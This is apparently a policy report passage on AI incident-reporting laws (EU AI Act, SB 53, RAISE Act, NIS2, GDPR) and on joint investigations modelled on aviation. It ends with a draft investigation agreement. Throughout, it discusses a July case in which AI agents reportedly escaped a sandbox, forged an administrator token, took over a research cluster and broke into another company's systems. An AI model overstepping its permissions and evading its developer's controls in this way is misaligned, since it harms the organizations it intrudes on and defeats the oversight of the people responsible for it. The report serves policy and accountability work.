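Companies can often choose whether to warn one another about an agent incident, but the law sometimes requires a report to a public authority. AI laws mostly place this duty on the developer, while cybersecurity and data protection laws mostly place it on the organization whose systems or data the agent reached. One incident can therefore require several reports on different timetables, or none. No AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the July intrusion. The harm was probably too small for California's law, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that European law may not cover.

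### Current duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As amended in July 2026, it allows at most 15 days to report most kinds of serious incident, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The duty has no practical effect yet because the same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

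The second duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires their developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

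California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". SB 53 allows 15 days (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

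Three other laws apply whether or not AI was involved. NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity, and the GDPR is the EU's data protection law. CIRCIA is a 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Its reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA had delayed that rule until May 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | What starts the clock | In force in December 2026? |
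|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The system's provider, usually its developer | Market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness of the incident | Not in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for companies that signed the code | Awareness that the model was involved | Yes |
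| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | No |
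| NIS2 | Incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Companies in listed sectors, including cloud providers | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a notification, a month more for a final report | Awareness of the incident | Yes, through national laws |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organization that controls the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | Awareness of the breach | Yes |
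| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident | Covered critical infrastructure companies | CISA | 72 hours; 24 after paying a ransom | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred | Not until CISA's final rule takes effect |

Both state laws also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Developers can make this report to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police.

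In the freight example, the AI laws would probably not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the loss of 400 bookings is far from a catastrophe. The GDPR might still apply if the bookings contained drivers' names, because it treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach. The warehouse would then have to decide whether the loss put any drivers at risk, though it seems unlikely that it did.

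### Whether the July intrusion qualified

SB 53 does not exempt unreleased models. It covers any model above the computing threshold, and the official reporting form has to ask whether the incident involved internal use. The difficulty is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
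- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The first and third branches require an injury, and the July intrusion injured nobody, so neither applies. Some summaries omit this requirement, including Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, which gives "loss of control" as an example of a reportable incident.

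Under the second branch, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or evading the developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but nothing public suggests damage near the threshold.

The deception branch is the only one with much room for argument, because it requires no harm. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not whether a model would deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply. The agents' forged administrator token could also reasonably count as a deceptive technique. But METR found that the agents rarely tried to hide from people, and the law does not define how to measure an increase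 in catastrophic risk.

State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the case "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so he may have known little about how the agents got past OpenAI's controls. The Institute for Law & AI considered the laws of California, New York and Illinois and said it was "far from clear" whether the case had to be reported.

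The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same four branches and the same evaluation exception as California's law, so the RAISE Act would have shortened the reporting deadline but made the case no easier to classify.

European law requires less harm before an incident must be reported, but whether the law covers the model is doubtful. The AI Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The research prototype behind most of the agents appears to fit that description.

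The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) provides a counterargument. A model can count as being on the market once its developer puts its own system built on that model into service. The Commission allows an exception for purely internal uses unless the model has systemic risk. A company that relied on a powerful unreleased model for its daily work might therefore have a duty to report. It is harder to argue that OpenAI put its prototype into service by testing it. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's duty to report on them would be clearer if that model was already on the European market.

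Even then, the incident has to be serious. The code's five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks, but the code uses the Act's definition of any term the Act defines. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stealing private code and data might count as a breach of fundamental rights law or as serious harm to property, depending on whose data it was and how much damage the theft caused.

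The reporting duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish a failure to report until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Hugging Face is more likely than OpenAI to have had a legal duty to report the data taken from its systems. If it knew by 13 July that the agents had reached Europeans' personal data, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline fell on 16 July, the day it disclosed the intrusion. But on that day it was still checking whether customers' data was affected, so the 72 hours may have started later. NIS2 would also apply if Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider or belongs to another listed sector.

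### Four possible starting points

The table assumes that the July case qualified and shows when a report would have been due. It includes the two earlier warnings at OpenAI, the 19 July alert, and the link with Hugging Face the next day.

| Clock starts | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: OpenAI investigates the scanning alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: OpenAI finds the compromised server | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
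| 19 July: monitoring raises an alert | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July: the companies make the link | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The day between the alert and the link matters little when a company has 15 days to report, but it is a third of a 72-hour deadline. The deadlines would also start at different points. California counts from the discovery of the incident. New York will count from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if nobody has formally decided that one did. New York's rule gives companies less reason to put off that decision.

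Under the code of practice, the time limit for reporting starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. On 19 July, OpenAI knew its model was involved only in the activity in its own network, so the takeover of the research cluster and the attack on Hugging Face might have had separate deadlines. The code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, as long as it meets the deadline for the first.

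OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, before any of the deadlines in the last two rows, so shortening those deadlines would have made little difference. The earlier rows matter more, because a report due 72 hours after OpenAI found the compromised server would have reached an authority by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No law in the first table clearly required such a report, because the agents had not yet done serious harm outside the company. Such a report might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem and an official reading the report could easily have thought so too.

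### What OpenAI told the authorities

The public learned the details of the incident from OpenAI's statements and outside investigators, not from an official filing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. Similar cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either. OpenAI later asked the state for stricter rules.

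If OpenAI also filed a confidential report with a regulator, the public might not know. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only for models below its computing threshold, but it does not prohibit developers from reporting doubtful cases.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, and asked for answers by 1 October (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The deadline was 73 days after the companies made the link.

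### Reporting in stages

A reporting law can require a short early notice, then an update, then a full analysis. NIS2 is the clearest example. Its 24-hour warning mainly has to indicate whether the incident looks malicious and whether it could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and the final report describes the likely root cause.

The code of practice has similar stages. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved, as far as the developer knows them. The root cause can be included in a later report. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

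In the July case, if the clock started on 20 July, NIS2's timetable would have required a warning by 21 July, a notification by 23 July and a full analysis by 23 August. The code's timetable would have required a first report by 25 July and an update by 22 August. The final report would have been due by 27 September if the incident counted as resolved on 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the research model. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, so either timetable looks achievable for a large company.

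The July case partly supports the Frontier Model Forum's objection that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. Both companies had to correct their early statements, and METR later contradicted their explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

But none of these corrections changed what other organizations needed to do in the first few days. By the end of 20 July, the two companies had most of the facts that belong in a first notice, such as whose agents were probably responsible and which credentials they had used. The unreliable information mostly concerned motives and other details that an early notice can leave out.

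The Institute for Law & AI argues that reports should be compulsory because AI companies know far more than governments about their technology and may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. Reports of real incidents can also help settle disagreements about the risks, but only if they are accurate. To prepare for the next incident, a government can use an early report in which the company states clearly what it does not yet know.

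Staged reporting therefore resolves most of the objection about reliability, but the staff who write the first notice may also be the ones trying to stop the agent. The company must also decide whether the incident qualifies, which could take longer than writing the notice if the test is as vague as "materially increased catastrophic risk". A clearer trigger would help more than a longer deadline. For example, a law could require a notice whenever an agent gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems.

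Both state laws allow a developer to amend its first report when it learns more but don't require it to, so an early mistake can stay on file uncorrected. The code is better in this respect because it makes updates compulsory. Both states protect honest mistakes to some extent, because their bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempt statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

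### Conflicting and duplicate duties

A report to an authority can conflict with an embargo on a software flaw. JFrog released its first patch on 27 July, four days after a 72-hour report would have been due. Describing the flaw in that report would have revealed it to more people while JFrog's customers were still exposed, but leaving it out would have hidden how the agents escaped. A sensible compromise would be to name the product in the first notice and describe the technical method after the patch is released.

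Preserving evidence can also conflict with a quick repair. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A company that wants to retrain a model at once would need to tell them first. This requirement seems reasonable because it protects the evidence.

Duplication is the more common problem. If every law had applied in July, OpenAI might have reported to the AI Office and California, while Hugging Face reported to a data protection authority and a national cyber response team. The owners of the other services that the agents used might also have had to report. Each authority would have received part of the information and might not have realized that another had a report on the same event. The companies could easily connect their filings by putting a shared incident reference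 number on each one.

Lawmakers have reduced some of the overlap. Article 73 narrows the duty for many high-risk systems whose providers already face equivalent rules, leaving only breaches of fundamental rights to report. For example, a bank reports a major technology failure under financial rules and files a second report under the AI Act only if the AI system has breached fundamental rights, such as by discriminating against loan applicants, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. When the Commission published its draft guidance, it asked for comments on how these regimes fit together (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In November 2025 it also proposed a single online entry point for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws.

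California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of their own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. Otherwise, New York's duties apply in addition to any others, so a report to California will not excuse a developer from reporting to New York.

Both states also accept reports from the public, which is useful when the developer doesn't know about an incident or decides that it doesn't qualify. Hugging Face could have filed such a report. The offices have to review developers' reports but can ignore those from the public.

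### Confidentiality and use against the reporter

California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential channel for AI incident reports, described on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from public records law in both California and New York. Officials in both states may share them with other parts of government, but California's must first consider risks to trade secrets and security. California will publish anonymized totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Only a few companies train models large enough to require reporting, so readers may be able to guess who was involved in a serious case.

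Authorities can use a report even if it is kept secret from the public. New York's office must consider sending incident reports to the state attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to report is a violation, but so is failing to follow the company's own published safety framework, so an honest report could expose a different violation. The law does not give private individuals a right to sue, and developers can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

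In Europe, the code of practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice, though it notes that reporting a data breach under the GDPR doesn't automatically lead to penalties. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that reports under Article 73 often lead to further action by regulators, who can order measures such as a product recall within seven days. Such measures don't contradict the code's principle, but a company deciding how candid to be will probably care more about the risk of a recall.

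The cyber laws offer firmer protection. Under NIS2, notifying an authority does not by itself increase a company's liability. CIRCIA goes further and keeps a report out of evidence in court, along with drafts and other records created solely to prepare it, but it does not protect the underlying logs. CIRCIA is a good model for AI incidents because it lets a company describe its mistakes frankly without letting it hide the original evidence by attaching it to a report.

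### The federal bills of 2026

In July 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents of this kind. Members of Congress made three relevant proposals that summer.

| Proposal | Status when published | What developers would report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 June | Unauthorized access to model weights, failure of risk-mitigation measures, or loss of control | 15 days |
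| Secure AI Development Act | Introduced in the Senate, 21 July | The stated purpose is better tracking and processing of AI incidents | None in the stated purpose |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, 23 July | Unauthorized access to model weights, deception of the developer, loss of control, or serious harm | 72 hours |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) drops the injury requirement that kept the July case out of California's law, so losing control of a model would be enough to count as an incident. But the draft also counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could cover every time a user talks a chatbot into breaking its rules, so the Frontier Model Forum's worry about a flood of trivial reports seems justified here.

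Two of the same lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill leaves out that trigger and cuts the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have no power to demand further evidence. The duty would cover any developer above the computing threshold, including those with revenue of $50 million or less, which the earlier draft exempted.

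The July case would probably qualify under the FRONTIER Act, because agents that leave a sandbox, take over their developer's server and attack another company are out of control on any ordinary reading. An agent that briefly reaches an off-limits website is a harder case, and defining "loss of control" would make the duty easier to apply. The bill would also replace the incident reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. If a court later struck down the federal duty but still let the bill override the state rules, developers might have no one to report to.

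AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the Senate bill. The bill's stated purpose matches that of a 2024 Senate bill, which would have created a database of voluntary reports. If the new bill also relies on voluntary reporting, it would help people learn from incidents that companies choose to share, but it would not have required OpenAI to report anything.

By September, three senators from both parties were negotiating another AI safety bill, and OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements, according to LaCasse.

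## Setting up a joint investigation

A joint investigation needs a leader that none of the companies controls, and early agreement on who sees the evidence and who decides what it means. Aviation has had rules on these matters for decades. The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also uses a "party system", which lets companies help gather the facts but not decide the causes.

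### Who leads an aviation investigation

The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, though it can delegate all or part of the work to another country or a regional body. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists the other countries that can send an official, called an accredited representative: the country where the aircraft is registered and those where its operator, designer and assembler are based. Airlines and manufacturers take part as advisers to their own country's representative. A country whose citizens died can send an expert, who may visit the scene and see facts cleared for release but has fewer rights than a representative.

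Annex 13 also covers cases where a country does not investigate. The other countries can ask it in writing to hand over the investigation, and if it does not reply within 30 days, the country that asked should investigate, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations.

In the United States, a senior NTSB employee called the investigator-in-charge chooses the parties. Under the NTSB's procedures (NTSB, 2021), a party must be an organization whose staff, activities or products were involved in the accident, and it must be able to send qualified technical people. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has a right to take part. The NTSB needs this help because it has only about 400 employees, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*.

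### What the parties may see and say

The investigator-in-charge controls the wreckage and the flight recorders. An airline has to preserve both until the NTSB takes custody. The NTSB can enter the site, subpoena documents and decide by itself when and how to test a part, so a manufacturer cannot examine a suspect component on its own.

Most of the fact-finding happens in groups, each led by an NTSB chair and covering one subject, such as engines or air traffic control. The parties' engineers join the groups where their knowledge is useful. Each engineer first signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold anything relevant. The form also bars lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages from taking part. At the end of the fieldwork, every member of a group signs its shared notes, writing any remaining objections beside the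 signature. Each party then gets a copy of every group's notes.

The parties can say very little in public. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) advises that a company can generally say anything it could have said the day before the accident. For example, an airline can give the date of an aircraft's last major inspection, but it cannot say that the aircraft had no maintenance problems relevant to the crash, because the investigation has to determine that. A party that breaks these rules can be removed from the investigation, after which it no longer sees the evidence about its own product. Removal is probably a stronger deterrent than the NTSB's fines, which the 2021 rules capped at $1,742.

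When a safety problem needs urgent repair, the rules allow a party to pass information to colleagues who need it for the fix, and to warn customers if the investigator-in-charge approves the text first.

### Who decides the findings

The parties check the groups' factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They can submit their own proposed causes and recommendations, which go into a public file. The NTSB's five-member board then votes on the findings at a public meeting where the parties cannot speak.

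Annex 13 gives other countries a larger role than the NTSB gives companies. Their accredited representatives can join the discussions about causes and recommendations, and the lead country must send them a draft of the final report. They normally have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The lead country can publish without their agreement, but it must either change the report to reflect their comments or, if they wish, attach the comments to it.

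For accidents that attract wide attention, the lead country should publish a preliminary report of established facts within 30 days. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. If it is late, the lead country has to publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

### Keeping safety apart from liability

Like the European and US rules, Annex 13 keeps safety investigations separate from proceedings over blame or liability. To support this, it protects the records that people would be least willing to hand over, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and drafts of the final report. A country can release them for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to current and future investigations.

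US law also keeps the NTSB's report out of evidence in civil suits for damages. As with incident reports under CIRCIA, the underlying facts can still be used in court, and the NTSB warns parties of this in the form they sign. A party that signs also gives up the right to claim legal privilege later over anything it received through the investigation.

The same division would suit AI investigations. Companies would still face legal risk, because a claimant's lawyers could use a published finding to work out where to look for evidence.

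### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. US law gives the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the lead in investigating collisions between military and civil aircraft, with military authorities taking part. Without this rule, either the military or the civil authorities might have claimed the case.

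The NTSB named the participants 12 days later. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists 11 parties:

- the airline, PSA
- the US Army and the FAA
- the airport authority
- three manufacturers: Sikorsky, GE Aerospace and Collins Aerospace
- four unions, representing controllers, pilots, flight attendants and machinists

Canada's transportation safety board sent an accredited representative, advised by the Canadian transport department and MHI RJ, the company now responsible for that type of jet.

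The NTSB split the work among 13 groups, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), which was written for the pilots' union, one of the parties to the investigation. Before the groups had finished, 37 days after the collision, the NTSB urged the FAA to close a stretch of helicopter route whenever aircraft were using certain runways. The transportation secretary acted at once, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The preliminary report came out on 11 March, 41 days after the collision and 11 days past Annex 13's target. Three days of public hearings followed in the summer.

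On 27 January 2026, two days before the anniversary, the board adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Many findings criticized the parties. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport but had not analysed it properly or acted in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews were routinely flying above the permitted height.

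The NTSB addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army, both of which were parties to the investigation. That would have been hard to imagine if the parties had shared the decision. This is good evidence that an investigator can rely on organizations for facts and still criticize them, although the NTSB could compel evidence and no AI investigator can.

The board cannot make anyone follow its advice. It had recommended for years that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions of other aircraft nearby. The FAA had not required this, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, a report on a February 2026 hearing. NTSB investigators calculated that one such system could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. By late March, both houses of Congress were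 working on bills to require action, and the NTSB supported a version that would address its recommendations, according to its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026).

### A public disagreement over Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Ethiopia led the investigation. The United States took part because Boeing designed and built the aircraft, and France's investigation bureau read the flight recorders. Ethiopia published its final report in late December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash.

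The report named MCAS as the only probable cause. This software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US and French investigators accepted that MCAS was central but thought the report said too little about how the crew had handled the aircraft. Both published their own comments, a step that Flightradar24, a flight-tracking company, called "highly unusual".

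Part of the dispute was about procedure. The NTSB had sent detailed comments and asked Ethiopia to attach them to its report if it did not adopt them. Ethiopia instead linked to an outdated version of the comments, and its report contained significant changes that were not in the last draft the NTSB had seen.

The NTSB concluded that the sensor failed because something, most likely a bird, hit it and broke off its vane. Ethiopia's final report left out the evidence the NTSB had provided for this. The NTSB also called the report's criticism of the lack of MCAS documentation for crews misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

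Each country had a national company's interests to consider, because Boeing is American and the Ethiopian government owns the airline. A similar dispute could easily arise over an AI agent, with the developer blaming the operator's instructions and the operator blaming the model. Annex 13 could not make the investigators agree, but the right to comment meant the objections were already in writing when the report appeared. An AI agreement should go a little further and require the lead to attach the latest version of each party's comments in full. Parties should also see any major change made after the last draft.

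### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. A 2021 executive order led to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were senior federal officials and security experts from private companies. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

Its best-known review was of a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online, a cloud email service. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read email at 22 organizations, including US government departments. In an April 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft could not say how the hackers had got the key. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and corrected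 it in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it.

The case shows that a board without legal powers can still reach harsh conclusions about a company that cooperates. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because the US government was both a victim and a major customer. A developer whose agent had damaged a small company would be under much less pressure.

Critics also objected to the board's membership. Some of its private members worked for companies that competed with the ones under review or sold them security services. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stepped aside from the Microsoft review, but recusal is awkward when most of the people with the right expertise work for a few large companies. The NTSB handles this better by using industry experts to establish facts and leaving the conclusions to people who don't work in the industry.

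In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. An executive order created the board, whereas an act of Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board, which makes the latter much harder to close. A permanent body for AI incidents would also need to be established by an act of Congress, or an administration could end an investigation halfway through.

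### How well the aviation model fits AI

The roles in an aviation investigation transfer fairly easily to AI incidents. A developer resembles the manufacturer, an operator resembles the airline, and suppliers resemble the makers of engines and instruments. For the July intrusion, an investigator would probably have named OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog, Modal and the storage service where the agents kept their files as parties. Four other features of AI incidents fit the aviation model less well.

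**The company under investigation holds the evidence.** An AI agent's logs contain whatever the company chose to keep, on machines it controls. Even METR's researchers, who worked inside OpenAI, had to rely on it to select and supply the transcripts. Aircraft, by contrast, carry recorders built for investigators, and a government agency can take the wreckage away. Contracts with other organizations can restrict access further. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, notes that confidentiality clauses typically stop companies in an AI supply chain from seeing each other's data. A joint agreement would have to override those clauses during an investigation.

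Annex 13 has a clear trigger, because an accident involves a death or serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft. The harms from AI are more varied. An agent might copy private code, spend someone's money or give dangerous medical advice, and no single panel would have the expertise for all three. The lead could form different groups for each case, as the NTSB does. Deciding which incidents to investigate is harder. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, and it can choose to investigate other transport accidents that it judges to be catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. Similar discretion would be useful for AI, because a minor incident that keeps happening may matter more than a single severe one.

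**Models change quickly.** Aircraft of one type may fly for decades, so a recommendation that arrives after a year still helps. OpenAI trained, used and shut down the prototype behind most of the July attack within about three months. A final report on Annex 13's timetable would be due in July 2027, and any advice about that model would be useless by then. Findings about monitoring, shared credentials or staff who misread an alert would stay useful for longer. An AI investigation should therefore aim to finish in about six months. It should also issue urgent recommendations as soon as the evidence supports them, as the NTSB did in Washington. The 30-day target looks realistic, because Hugging Face published a detailed timeline less than three weeks after the break-in.

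**No treaty sets who leads the investigation of an AI incident.** In aviation, the country where the crash happened leads. That rule is hard to apply to the July agents, which passed through the systems of at least four companies, and the country where a server stands may have little to do with the case. The closest equivalent would give the lead to the affected organization's country. That country has less reason to protect the developer than the developer's own country does, but it may have no investigators who understand AI agents, and the affected organization may have made mistakes of its own. Until governments agree on a rule, companies can name an independent lead by contract.

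No lead investigator directed the work in July. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each published an account, with some cooperation between them, and nobody had the authority to request all the evidence or resolve differences between the accounts. However, aviation's rule against parties speaking in public would have done some harm here. Hugging Face's timeline gave other companies useful details a month before OpenAI's report, and outsiders found discrepancies by comparing the two. A party to an AI investigation should probably be free to publish facts from its own records, after showing them to the lead investigator, but not its opinion of the causes or anything it learned from the other parties.

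### Objections from the companies' lawyers

Trade secrets are the most obvious worry, because an agent's transcripts can reveal how a developer trains its models, and a competitor could learn a lot from them. The NTSB has a workable procedure in which a company marks each confidential page, and the NTSB publishes the contents only when they are needed to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, after at least 10 days' notice. However, the NTSB can show one party's secrets to another during the investigation, and an AI developer may reasonably refuse to accept that. The lead could keep the transcripts in a secure room and give the other parties only the extracts that concern them. Rival developers with no part in the incident would have no claim to join the investigation.

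Legal privilege is harder to deal with. After a serious incident, a company often has its lawyers direct the internal review so that it can keep the results out of court. Sharing that review with outsiders may end the protection. The NTSB requires parties to hand over the findings of their internal reviews and identify anything privileged, then decides whether the investigation requires publishing that material. A private investigator could not offer the same assurance, because a contract between companies does not bind a court. The best answer is for the investigator to request only the logs, settings and staff interviews, since it can do without the lawyers' assessment of them. Companies should have their engineers record the facts separately from any legal advice.

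Antitrust law restricts what competitors may discuss, and two AI developers could become parties to the same investigation if one agent used models from both. They would have legitimate reasons to exchange technical facts about the incident, but not to discuss prices, customers or release dates. An agreement to delay a product could be illegal even if both thought it safer. The lead can reduce this risk by passing information between the companies rather than having them meet alone. The lead should also make the recommendations, and each company should decide by itself whether to follow them. These steps would not protect the companies from every lawsuit, and guidance from competition authorities would help.

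The most serious objection to a joint investigation is that someone might be prosecuted. Breaking into a computer system is a crime in most countries, and it is unclear how the law applies when an agent does it without instructions. Staff who ignored a warning may refuse to talk. The NTSB lets a witness bring one representative, who can be a lawyer but cannot answer for them. Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, but not when a crime is suspected. A private investigation can protect witnesses even less, since it cannot promise that police will not demand its interview notes. Refusing to take part would not protect the company's logs, because police can obtain those with a warrant. Police and safety investigators can each work from an identical copy of digital evidence, which they cannot do with wreckage. Protecting interviews would require a law modelled on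 Annex 13, and until one exists the lead should warn witnesses that their statements may not stay confidential.

### A draft agreement

The agreement below is meant for companies to sign before an incident. The last column shows which terms have a precedent and which are new.

| Term | Draft wording | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | The parties name an investigator, and a substitute, with no financial interest in any of them. The lead controls the shared evidence and alone decides the findings. If the lead has not started within seven days of a request, the substitute takes over. | **Partly.** The NTSB has sole control and decides alone. Annex 13 allows a takeover, but after 30 days. Having companies choose the lead is new. |
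| Parties | Any organization that built, ran or supplied the agent, or was affected by it, may join if it sends technical staff. Lawyers, insurers and people directly involved in the incident may not represent it. | **Yes.** These are close to the NTSB's rules, except that the NTSB can turn an organization away. |
| Scope | The investigation covers what happened, why, and how each party detected and responded to it. It makes recommendations but no findings of blame or liability. | **Yes.** Annex 13 and the NTSB both work this way. |
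| Access | Within 24 hours, each party seals a copy of its records and sends the lead their digital fingerprints. The lead may search the originals, interview staff and run tests on the exact model version. No party may withhold relevant information or rely on a confidentiality clause with another party. | **Partly.** The NTSB has similar powers over physical evidence, but by law. Access to a model and the use of fingerprints are new. |
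| Confidentiality | Parties mark their secrets. The lead publishes these only to support a key finding or recommendation, after 10 days' notice. Nothing here delays a legal report or a warning to an affected organization. | **Mostly.** The first two sentences follow the NTSB. The exemption for warnings is broader than the NTSB's, which requires permission. |
| Dissent | Parties have 14 days to comment on the draft and on any later change to a finding. The lead either adopts a comment or attaches its latest version in full. | **Yes.** Annex 13 gives countries this right, with 30 days to comment. Extending it to changes made after the draft is new. |
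| Publication | The lead publishes urgent recommendations at any time, established facts within 30 days and a final report within six months. No party can veto publication. Parties may publish facts from their own records after showing them to the lead. Anyone who receives a recommendation replies within 90 days. | **Partly.** The 30-day and 90-day limits come from Annex 13, which allows 12 months for the final report. Letting parties publish their own facts departs from the NTSB's rules. |

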